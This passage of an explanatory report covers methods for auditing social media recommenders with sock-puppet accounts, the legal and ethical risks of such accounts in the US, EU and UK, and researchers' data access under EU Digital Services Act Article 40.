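Auditors can save money on the choices that made no significant difference. Chandio and colleagues paid $8 a month for each logged-in account, and browser cookies seem to work about as well. But some of these comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The interval for watching 50% or 25% of a video runs from −3.5 to 1.5 million views, wide enough to include an effect as large as the starting video's. Watching even 10% of a long video may also exceed the roughly 30 seconds YouTube reportedly requires to count a view. The finding on watch time shouldn't be applied to TikTok, where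 videos are much shorter and playing one four times did make a difference.

Chandio and colleagues also looked at two audits that reached opposite conclusions about YouTube's political lean. The audits differed in how they maintained their accounts, how much of each video they watched and how they chose starting videos. Chandio and colleagues suggest that any of these differences could matter, but their own results make the choice of starting videos the most likely explanation.

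### Two answers from the same data

Auditors can also disagree after the data are collected. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested the claim that TikTok secretly limits the reach of one side of political disputes. They collected 556,946 records by checking the public view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for nearly four weeks, without using sock puppets.

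In one study, treating each hourly record on Israel and Palestine as independent gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶ for the gap in reach between the two sides. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. Reducing each creator's videos to one figure and comparing creators gave a p-value of 0.81. The first analysis ignored the correlation between records of the same video.

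To measure how misleading this was, they assigned the accounts to sides at random, so that no real difference could exist, and ran both tests thousands of times. The creator-level test wrongly reported a difference about 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%, while the hourly test did so 95% of the time. They also tried 24 defensible ways of analysing the data, and 19 produced a significant result, though not always in the same direction. With only a few dozen creators per topic, the study can't rule out a modest difference in reach, but it does show how two teams acting in good faith could report opposite results from the same data.

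### What differs between audits

Even two well-designed audits may measure different versions of the same platform, because platforms constantly test changes on some of their users. In X's published code, Bekavac and Mayer found that X sets many ranking values while the system runs and can give different values to different experiment groups. If X is testing a change on 10% of users, there is an 18% chance (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) that exactly one account in a matched pair falls into the test. The auditor would probably attribute the resulting difference to whatever the pair was meant to test. Chandio and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by running at least eight synchronised crawls for each choice.

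Mosnar and colleagues warn that audits of the same platform started a few days apart can differ simply because other videos have become popular, although the few scenarios they repeated soon afterwards gave similar results. The length of an audit also matters, since Morosini and colleagues' results on X shifted during the first week before settling.

Most TikTok audits have used the website, but about two-thirds of visits to TikTok come from mobile devices. Kaplan and colleagues note that nobody seems to know whether the recommender behaves the same way on both, and that the website long lacked many of the app's features. The choice of interface may help explain why audits disagree about TikTok's politics. Ibrahim and colleagues used phones, whereas Pecher and colleagues used the website and signalled interest partly through likes and bookmarks. If TikTok ignored those, their accounts sent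 a weaker signal than the researchers intended. The audits also took place a year apart, so the interface is only one possible explanation.

Country affects what accounts are shown, but the size of the effect again depends on the measure. When Mosnar and colleagues compared all the hashtags on each video, the feeds of their accounts in the United States were 25–38% alike, and the feeds of accounts in different countries were about a tenth as similar. When a single shared hashtag was enough to count as a match, the figures were 80–90% for American accounts and about 65% for accounts in different countries.

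### Accounts that disappear

Platforms have good reason to remove fake accounts, since spammers and propagandists use them. Each removal leaves an auditor with missing data, which biases the result if the removed accounts would have seen something different from the accounts that remain.

Suppose 20 accounts share an interest, and the topic fills 30% of the feed for ten of them and 60% for the other ten. The true average is 45%. Accounts that are shown little to like may look more like bots, so the platform might suspend six of the first ten and none of the second ten. The remaining 14 would average 51%, and the audit would overstate how strongly the platform personalises.

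Account bans and flags could have skewed the results of Mosnar and colleagues' audit. TikTok banned 20 accounts, nearly half of the total, which was about 42 if every scenario ran as listed. Most of the bans after the audit fell on accounts that had only watched videos and never liked or followed. In Italy, TikTok removed accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit. The German account failed to complete its sessions after TikTok flagged it as suspicious. It was the only foreign account whose feed resembled the American ones, and the researchers suspect this was because it saw fewer videos. A reader who didn't know about the flag might conclude that TikTok treats Germans and Americans alike.

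Silent restriction, often called shadow-banning, is harder to handle because the account keeps working. The platform may discount the account's likes or show it a more generic feed, and the auditor would then record weak personalisation that no ordinary user experiences. Data requests can reveal unrecorded actions, but they don't show whether the platform has put an account in a different category.

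Auditors can at least test whether account losses were uneven across groups. Morosini and colleagues found no significant difference in how long accounts lasted in their four groups, which averaged 12.8 to 13.4 days. Their test excluded accounts that failed X's checks at sign-up, and they argue that these failures only reduced the sample size because accounts in the same group were interchangeable. But 219 of the planned 280 baseline accounts passed the checks, compared with 191 of the 280 given a different location. If failures were unrelated to group, differences in pass rates at least as large as those among the four groups would occur about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence of a problem, but internet addresses could plausibly affect both X's checks and its recommendations.

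For their TikTok election audit, Ibrahim and colleagues paired each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week. To keep the paired records comparable in length, they shortened the longer one if the other account stopped early, and they dropped pairs in which either account had watched fewer than 150 videos. These steps can't correct for a platform that suspends one kind of account more readily, and they discard data the team has already collected.

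### Remedies and what they cost

Publishing the code and the recorded feeds is the easiest remedy. With the original recommendations, a later team could recalculate the results and see whether the available videos had changed. Mosnar and colleagues published both. But code written for TikTok's website soon stops working, since the page structure changed several times during their study, so a published script is more useful as a record of the method than as a way to repeat the audit.

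Saving only links isn't enough, because posts disappear. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared the posts shown to puppets on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' official data services returned weeks or months later. By then, some posts were unavailable because of deletions, moderation or changes to account settings. The puppets ran on SOAP, an open-source tool that saves everything the platform sends to the browser.

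Synchronised controls at least double the number of accounts, and testing several choices multiplies it again. Repeating audits over time adds more work. If each repeat took nine person-months, a yearly audit of one platform would occupy one researcher for most of the year. Mosnar and colleagues nevertheless recommend regular audits across several platforms, with more of the labelling automated, because researchers can't tell a change in the algorithm from a change in the method using a single audit. Running the old method alongside any new one for a while would help to separate the two.

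Platforms could exempt registered research accounts from removal, as Mosnar and colleagues suggest. Auditors would then stop losing accounts, but the company would know which accounts were testing it. Bekavac and Mayer propose that platforms publish their current settings and keep released code up to date with the live system, which would let auditors match changes in their results to changes in the software. Companies are likely to object that this exposes trade secrets or helps spammers.

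Reporting lost accounts costs almost nothing. Nor does reporting every measure tried, though a team may have to admit that its headline depends on one of them. For outsiders to check an audit, its report must state:

- the dates, country and language, and whether the accounts used the website or the app
- how the auditors trained the accounts, where each test started, how long it ran and what rule decided every action
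- how many accounts the auditors planned, created, lost and excluded in each group, and why
- what ran alongside as a control, and how much identical accounts differed
- how the auditors labelled items, and how often the labels were wrong
- every measure calculated, and whether the analysis treats accounts or videos as independent
- whether the platform recorded the accounts' actions, and how the auditors checked
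- where to find the code and the saved feeds

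## Is it lawful and ethical to run fake accounts?

The large social media platforms forbid fake accounts, automated data collection or both, and most of the puppet audits described so far broke those rules. An audit report detailed enough for outsiders to check also documents the violations. Terms of service are a contract between the company and the user. When a researcher breaks them, the company usually deletes the accounts, sometimes bans the researcher and occasionally sues. Criminal liability depends on other laws, and in the United States that risk has fallen considerably since 2018 but has not disappeared.

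### Why platforms ban them

Sock-puppet audits use accounts with false names, automated behaviour and disguised locations, as spammers and propagandists do. Meta has reported removing hundreds of millions of fake Facebook accounts in a single quarter, too many for anyone to check the motive behind each one.

Privacy is also a serious reason. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a University of Cambridge academic used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken it, and passed the data to a political consultancy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. Since then, the company has had reason to be wary of outsiders who say they are collecting data for research.

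These reasons are weaker for a puppet that only scrolls, since it sends no spam and sees only what the platform shows it. But spammers would abuse an exemption for anyone who claimed to be a researcher. The bans also let a company shut down research because it dislikes the findings.

### Is it hacking?

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1984 and makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If a website's terms define what is authorised, signing up under a false name could count as hacking.

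In 2016, four academics and a journalism organisation challenged the law in court. One of them, Christian Sandvig, had warned in a 2014 paper on auditing algorithms that the law could make fake accounts unworkable. Two others, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether candidates' rankings depended on race or gender.

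The case produced two rulings that people often confuse. In March 2018, Judge John Bates dismissed most of the claims but let Wilson and Mislove argue that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech. He did not decide whether their research was legal. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) note in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that the ruling recognised a "First Amendment interest in harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to target websites".

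In March 2020, Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. He did not decide the free-speech question. On his reading, people access a computer without authorisation only if they get past an "authentication gate", such as a password check that confirms who they are. Wilson and Mislove would log in with usernames and passwords they had created themselves and pay any fees, so they would not be bypassing anything. Bates noted that few people read the terms and that companies can change them at will. He also warned that the government's interpretation risked "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction".

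Researchers sometimes cite the case for more than it decided. In a footnote, Morosini and colleagues write that a 2018 decision "allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms of service for research purposes". The decision they link to is the 2020 one, and it gave no such permission. It found that one criminal statute did not apply, and Bates noted that breaking the terms might still lead to civil liability. His reasoning also has nothing to do with research, since it would protect a bored teenager with a fake profile equally well. He dismissed the case as moot, so no order stops the government from prosecuting researchers. ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020), a law firm's note, adds that the decision doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia. (Morosini and colleagues also worked with a law clinic, so they were not relying on the footnote alone.)

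Bates did not decide whether using false or borrowed business credentials to enter a private part of a site would be a crime, or what happens after a company sends someone a letter telling them to stop. He cited an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that a person can break the CFAA after the owner explicitly revokes permission. An auditor who keeps replacing banned accounts after receiving such a letter therefore has a weaker legal position than one the platform has never contacted.

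The Supreme Court made the narrow reading much safer to rely on in 2021. *Van Buren v. United States* concerned a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. Ohm's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes the ruling as ending a dispute between appeals courts that had lasted more than a decade. By the same logic, an account holder who scrolls through a feed for research rather than fun is not hacking. But the court did not say that only technical barriers count as limits on access.

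In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. An audit of a recommender probably doesn't qualify, because the policy is about finding security flaws. But in announcing the policy, the department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites does not by itself justify federal charges. That covers Wilson and Mislove's plan almost exactly. A later administration can change the policy.

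### Is it fraud?

Xiao and colleagues discovered another risk while planning a study of age-verification systems. They had designed the study to avoid unauthorised access, and a legal clinic then told them that their real problem was fraud law, since they would be showing the systems false information. The broadest federal offence is wire fraud, for which a prosecutor has to prove:

- a deception that matters to the victim
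- an intent to defraud
- the use of interstate communications, which some courts infer from use of the internet
- a loss of money or property if the scheme succeeded

A puppet with a false name and location could easily meet the first and third requirements. The others are much harder to prove, because a platform doesn't obviously lose any property when a fake account scrolls through its feed. But the Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can be property. Companies call their recommenders trade secrets, so a prosecutor could argue that an audit obtains those secrets by deceit.

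The auditor could reply that they see only what the company already shows to anyone who signs up. Courts have sometimes protected undercover journalists. In *Desnick v. ABC*, an appeals court rejected a fraud claim against reporters who secretly filmed an eye clinic, partly because a plan to expose bad practices is not a fraudulent scheme. That reasoning is easier to apply to an audit that finds wrongdoing than to one that finds nothing.

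The best-known prosecution Xiao and colleagues cite is that of Aaron Swartz, who downloaded a large part of the JSTOR archive of academic papers. Prosecutors treated the steps he took to disguise his computer's network identity as wire fraud. Swartz died in 2013 before his trial, so no court ruled on that theory. In Meta's later case against the scraping company Bright Data, a court refused to treat hiding behind other internet addresses as unlawful deception, because such addresses change all the time. This is mildly reassuring for audits that use VPNs to make accounts appear to be in another state.

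Identity documents are a bigger problem. In most of the audits that used fake teenage accounts, researchers only had to enter a date of birth. If platforms start requiring official identification, researchers would need forged documents, and separate federal laws punish making or using them. Xiao and colleagues describe a court that let a racketeering claim proceed against anti-abortion activists who had used a fake ID to enter a Planned Parenthood conference. Stricter age checks could therefore make it much riskier to test whether those checks work.

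Copyright law can also cause trouble for auditors who share their tools. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, and the CAPTCHAs that platforms use to stop bots arguably count as such controls. Some exemptions protect researchers who bypass a control themselves, but those set by regulation do not cover distributing the tools. A team that publishes its audit code should check whether the code solves CAPTCHAs.

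These risks are greater for some researchers than for others. A tenured professor is secure enough to be a test case, but a graduate student on a visa could lose the right to stay in the country. Universities may also tell researchers to drop a project to avoid being the first to litigate the issue.

### Breach of contract

The dispute between hiQ Labs and LinkedIn shows why defeating a hacking claim may not be enough to avoid liability. hiQ sold employers analyses of their staff, made largely by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. It won on the question of whether scraping public pages broke the CFAA. But it had also hired contractors to check people's identities while logged in, and they began using fake profiles when LinkedIn caught them, according to Proskauer's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (2022). ZwillGen (2022) reports that the court found hiQ liable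 for breach of contract over those profiles but left many other issues for trial. The next month, hiQ agreed to a judgment of $500,000, according to Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022). The agreement set no precedent, and hiQ was a business rather than a research group.

Companies have since lost some contract claims over scraping, but these decisions protect sock-puppet audits less than they protect scraping. In May 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) dismissed X's suit against Bright Data. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) explains that the court found that X's contract claims conflicted with federal copyright law. But the court stressed that the case concerned only data X had made public, whereas an auditor usually has to log in to see a personalised feed and has to accept the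 platform's terms to open an account.

Researchers' main protection is that their breaches of platforms' terms cost the platforms very little. Xiao and colleagues say the damages a company can recover are typically zero or close to it, provided the research didn't seriously damage the site. X has tried to change this by setting the amount in advance, in terms that took effect in November 2024 and demand $15,000 per million posts from anyone who accesses more than a million in 24 hours. Morosini and colleagues' accounts were running on X at the time, but recorded only a little over 200,000 exposures in more than three weeks.

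X also tried to recover much larger losses from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It sued in 2023, saying that the centre's reports that X was failing to remove hateful posts had driven advertisers away. *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that X sued over how the centre had collected the posts and did not claim that the reports were defamatory. The court's March 2024 order in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* dismissed the hacking claim and struck out the others, including breach of contract, under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants quickly end lawsuits that target public advocacy.

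X appealed and called the dispute a "garden-variety contract- and tort-law case", according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, disagreed, arguing in a post co-written by Nayar that X wants to punish the centre for its criticism. The Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of X's case at the hearing. One judge questioned the contract damages and another doubted that the centre could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. As of early December 2026, news reports had not mentioned a ruling.

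X did better in Texas, in a case much closer to a sock-puppet audit. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, had published screenshots of big companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. X alleged that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and major brands, and had refreshed the feed until the pairings appeared. X said this produced 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as an ordinary user would see. In August 2024, a federal judge let the suit go ahead. X's newer terms require disputes to be heard in Texas courts, where auditors may not be able to rely on California's anti-SLAPP law.

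The argument in the Texas case was largely about ecological validity. As with the campaign groups' tests of children's feeds, a contrived account can show that something happens but not how often. An auditor who claims only that it can happen is probably safer in court.

### Stopping research without a lawsuit

Platforms can also stop research by closing the researchers' accounts. The Ad Observatory at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021, after warning the team to stop, Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and her colleagues. It said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and that its privacy settlement with the FTC required it to act. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, and an FTC official wrote publicly that the settlement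 did not prevent such research. Xiao and colleagues note that users have little right to be on a platform, which makes a suspension hard to fight.

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, ended a similar project that summer. About 1,500 volunteers had installed its extension, which recorded the Instagram posts in their feeds. The group had reported that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook told the group that the project broke its terms of service and European data-protection law, because the feeds included posts by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, closed the project and deleted the data. Facebook denied threatening to sue, and no court ruled on either complaint.

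Neither project used fake accounts. Replacing puppets with volunteers makes an audit more realistic, but gives the company an additional privacy objection.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website owner may use its terms to restrict how others use a database that neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects. But the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them, and contract terms can't remove that right. It is unclear whether researchers have lawful access when they register a puppet under a false name.

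The GDPR applies because a saved post with a username is personal data, even if anyone can read it. The auditor needs a legal basis for keeping it, such as a university's public task or a legitimate interest that outweighs the poster's. Posts that reveal political opinions, health or sexual orientation have extra protection, which matters for audits that sort posts by politics. The law allows exceptions for research and for information that people have plainly made public themselves, but the second exception wouldn't cover a post about someone else's illness.

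Researchers don't have to notify everyone whose post they save if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must then limit what they collect and protect it, usually by removing or replacing names. These requirements conflict with the advice to save whole feeds so that others can check the results, and are partly why Rijsbosch and colleagues withheld their videos. The DSA gives researchers access to some platform data under Article 40, but it doesn't create a general right to run fake accounts.

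Britain has similar data-protection rules but a different fraud law. The Fraud Act 2006 requires dishonesty and an intention to gain or cause a loss in money or other property, and English courts have been reluctant to treat confidential information as property. An auditor who wants only to publish how a feed behaves therefore seems less at risk of a fraud charge there than in the United States. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is harder to assess. It punishes access that a person knows is unauthorised, and Parliament passed it without a defence for research.

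The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave British ministers the power to make platforms provide information to independent researchers studying online safety. Ofcom, the communications regulator, set out options that year, including new duties on platforms and an independent body to manage access. Researchers can't get data under the Act until ministers write regulations. The Act also doesn't authorise fake accounts, so whether British auditors can lawfully use them still depends on the general law.

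### When regulators pose as users

Public authorities have long used false identities, and a 2017 regulation lets EU consumer-protection authorities make test purchases under a cover identity. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a Black housing tester could sue a company that had lied to her about vacancies, even though she never meant to rent.

New Mexico's case against Meta is the most prominent recent example on social media. Investigators opened accounts posing as children on Facebook and Instagram, and the state sued in December 2023, saying the accounts had received sexual messages and material. A judge let the case against the company proceed. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The jury also saw internal company documents, so it is unclear how much the decoy accounts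 influenced the verdict.

Platforms say their bans on fake accounts apply to public officials too. In 2018, Facebook told the police in Memphis, Tennessee, to stop using fake accounts after the department had used one to watch activists. The case also shows that fake accounts can be used for surveillance as well as accountability.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can instead require a company to demonstrate or test its systems while officials watch. The officials don't have to deceive anyone, but the company knows which session is the test.

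### Deceiving software and deceiving people

A puppet that watches and skips videos deceives mainly a ranking algorithm. Xiao and colleagues consider this less troubling than deceiving people, but add that deceiving people indirectly is still deception. They contrast such audits with a 2011 study in which 102 automated accounts connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users who didn't know the accounts were fake. They think an ethics board should ideally review studies like that one, and the researchers should tell the users afterwards.

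In 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI-written comments to try to change people's minds on a Reddit forum, with some accounts posing as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. After the moderators revealed the experiment, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers agreed not to publish. Accounts in a recommender audit rarely need to talk to anyone, and those run by Morosini and colleagues never posted. Wilson and Mislove's plan required posting, so they intended to label every fictitious job advert and profile as not real.

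Xiao and colleagues would accept deception if a less deceptive method wouldn't work, the study is valuable enough, and bystanders suffer little or no harm. An audit of protections for children usually meets the first condition, because an adult's account can't show what a platform recommends to a 13-year-old. Avoiding harm to bystanders needs more care, since a puppet's likes and viewing time can affect what other people see.

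In a large audit of popular topics, the puppets' engagement has a negligible effect on what real users see, but it could matter for an obscure video that promotes self-harm. If the video has ten likes and 30 puppets with the same instructions all like it, it then has 40, and the platform may show it to more real teenagers. Auditors can reduce this risk by signalling interest only through viewing time, although that also counts as engagement. They can also run fewer accounts on the most dangerous subjects, though this makes the results less precise.

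Fake accounts also cost advertisers a little money. Baumann and colleagues' accounts watched 128,148 videos on TikTok. If a quarter of those had been advertisements priced at $10 per thousand views, advertisers would have paid about $320 for views by fake accounts.

Accounts that pose as children may attract messages from adults trying to contact real children. Auditors should decide beforehand that they will not reply, will not use photographs of actual children, and will report anything that looks criminal. They also need a plan for illegal images, because American law has no research exemption for possessing sexual images of children. Software that automatically saves every video could therefore put the research team in breach of the law.

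University review boards often have little to say about these questions because their job is to protect human subjects. Under American rules, an audit that observes only software and public posts may not have any. Morosini and colleagues, for instance, obtained an exception. Xiao and colleagues warn that many academics wrongly assume ethics approval also settles whether a study is legal.

The people most exposed to harmful content in an audit are often those who label it. Eltaher's team labelled 3,000 videos by hand, and someone who labels self-harm videos all day sees far more of them than most users do. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle claims by moderators who said such work had damaged their mental health. Research teams can blur images, mute the sound, keep sessions short and let people refuse a topic without giving a reason. A language model can do most of the sorting,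 but people still have to check a sample of its labels, including those for some of the worst videos.

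## What data must platforms give researchers under the EU Digital Services Act?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to share two kinds of data with researchers. Researchers can ask a company directly for public data on its service, such as posts and their view counts. For internal data, such as records of what individual users saw, they apply to a national regulator, which can then order the company to provide it. Getting data from the platforms this way would reduce researchers' need to break the platforms' terms. Before the DSA, researchers depended on companies' voluntary schemes, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. The Irish regulator has a large role because many of the companies have their EU base in Ireland.

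| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups, who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can protect the data and need it for their project | "Vetted researchers", who meet the same conditions, belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge |
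| Who decides | The platform, at least at first | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible | A date that the regulator sets |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | Studying systemic risks in the EU, and how well the platform's measures against them work |

A campaign group such as Global Witness can use the public-data route but may not qualify for access to non-public data, because EU law defines a research organisation as one whose main goal is scientific research or teaching that involves such research.

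### The risks that platforms have to assess

The term "systemic risks" comes from Article 34 of the DSA, which requires each company to assess, at least once a year, the risks that arise from the design or use of its service. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. The company has to consider how its recommender system affects each risk, so Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, writes that these rules move scrutiny from content to the systems that distribute it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) add that a company that identifies such risks will probably also have to carry out a data-protection impact assessment.

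Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. Its examples include changing the recommender system and prominently marking deepfakes. Since these are measures a platform "may" take, leaving some deepfakes unmarked doesn't automatically break the law. A regulator would have to show that the platform's measures as a whole were inadequate. One piece of evidence a regulator could start from is the SIMODS project's sample of widely viewed posts from six platforms, in which Science Feedback found a visible AI mark on only 16.5% of the misleading AI-generated posts.

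Under Article 37, each company also pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, and publishes the results. Auditors sometimes disagree with their clients. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks in 2026, and its auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). But Scott and Jahangir caution that these documents don't establish whether the companies keep users safe. For example, X is under investigation over sexual images that its Grok chatbot generated without people's consent, yet its 2026 assessment treated such images mostly as a risk from AI content made elsewhere.

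Figures that a company picks can be of little use to outsiders. In its assessment, for example, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Without the number of uploads in the same area and period, outsiders can't calculate what share of videos were AI-generated, and without the number of views they can't measure exposure. Scott and Jahangir add that it is unclear whether the total covers all the synthetic content on the platform. A vetted researcher could request the upload and view counts.

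The European Commission enforces these duties on the largest services and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. On 3 December 2026 it accused Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated impersonations of public figures. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists publicly available outside evidence among the sources for the finding, so independent research can be used directly as evidence in a case. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported in November that the EU wanted changes to the For You feed. Puppet audits have long tested for this kind of effect.

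### How a vetted request works

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the procedure for access to non-public data. It is a "delegated act" that fills in the details of Article 40. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises the DSA nationally and vets researchers.

1. The lead researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator where the platform has its EU base or to the one in the researcher's own country. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that the home coordinator only gives a first assessment, and the platform's coordinator decides.
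2. The platform's coordinator has 80 working days to issue a "reasoned request" to the company or tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
4. If the company still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation. The coordinator may decline. Mediation has to start within 20 working days of the company's request and end within 40 more, at the company's expense. If it fails, the coordinator's decision stands.
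5. The company provides the data by the date in the request.

If everyone uses the full time allowed, the first four steps take about 33 weeks, and the company must then deliver the data by the date in the request.

A company can object only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would create significant security weaknesses or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. Under the delegated act, commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can be a reason to change how researchers get the data, for instance by adding security requirements. X withheld its recommender's ranking weights from the public on security grounds, but a coordinator could decide that vetted researchers may inspect them under controlled conditions.

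One such condition is a secure processing environment, a computer system that lets researchers analyse data without taking copies away. Either the platform or a third party can run it. The operator must give each researcher a personal login, record who accesses what, and provide enough computing power. The platform can't forbid standard analysis software or impose its own rules on deleting data unless the request allows it, and it must supply codebooks and logs of changes to the data. These rules address difficulties that auditors face. When they find a sudden shift in a feed, for example, they usually can't tell whether the platform changed its software that week.

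The delegated act also weakens the privacy argument that Facebook used against New York University's Ad Observatory. It states that Article 40(4) legally obliges platforms to share the personal data a request covers, which gives them a basis under the GDPR for doing so. Researchers still need their own legal basis and must show that they have assessed the risks to the people in the data. The act includes rules for transferring data outside the EU, so teams based elsewhere can presumably apply if they study risks in Europe.

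### How many researchers have received data?

The portal opened in late October 2025, but no approval or delivery of data seems to have become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, and that these were still under assessment. The Commission said the meeting aimed to help launch the first requests. Matheson, an Irish law firm, wrote in 2026 that it expected Ireland's coordinator to issue its first request soon.

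Researchers had planned many more requests beforehand. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) drew 116 responses, and Mason Hayes & Curran, another Irish firm, reports that 103 of those researchers planned a total of 602 requests in the first year. The 49 applications came in over nearly seven months. Survey respondents are keener on data access than most researchers, and some may have waited to see how the first applicants fared.

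The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is an early applicant's account of a rejected request for TikTok data. The team applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Ireland's coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, close to the 80-day limit, finding that it failed five of seven criteria. The reasons included insufficient proof that the team was independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. Two members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot of the procedure, so the team was probably familiar with the rules.

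Later applicants can learn from these paperwork faults, and the coordinators are writing guidance. But a university lawyer has to sign some of these documents, and a doctoral student on a three-year contract has time for only a few eight-month application rounds.

### Public data in practice

The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the delegated act doesn't cover public data. No coordinator vets researchers who request public data, which should make access faster but leaves the platform to decide whether they qualify.

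The SIMODS team asked six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language in December 2024 and again in October 2025. Only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube let the team use their programming interfaces, but making the data comparable took extra work. For Facebook, Instagram and X, the researchers used the sites' own search functions and third-party tools instead. Science Feedback says the barriers to public data have no technical justification, and LinkedIn's sample seems to support that.

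A random sample would have let the team estimate how common misleading posts are on a platform. Instead, the team had to search for chosen keywords, and the project's researchers have since studied separately how much the choice of keywords changes the results.

Science Feedback also reports that no platform cooperated on non-public data, including records of which accounts earn money from their posts. This is weaker evidence about Article 40 because the delegated act took effect on 29 October 2025, only two days before the project's collection period ended. In addition, a company has no duty under Article 40(4) to give researchers data until a coordinator issues a reasoned request.

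### Enforcement and court cases

X is the only company that the Commission has fined over researchers' access to data. The €120 million fine, imposed in December 2025, also covered X's advertising archive and blue verification ticks. X has promised to screen applications faster, provide public data for free and stop using its terms to prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The last promise is a large change because X's terms demand $15,000 per million posts from heavy scrapers.

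The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, considered X's plan insufficient overall, mainly because of its arrangements for an outside audit of the changes. The Commission accepted the plan anyway on 16 July 2026, after clarifying several points that X has to consider. X has six months to carry it out, so researchers won't be able to judge the result until 2027.

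Cases against the other large platforms are less advanced. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

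Both companies have since settled other parts of their cases. TikTok made commitments on its advertising archive in December 2025. Meta's commitments, which became binding on 30 November 2026, concern how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* doesn't mention researchers. More than a year after the preliminary findings, the Commission doesn't seem to have made a final decision on researchers' access at either company.

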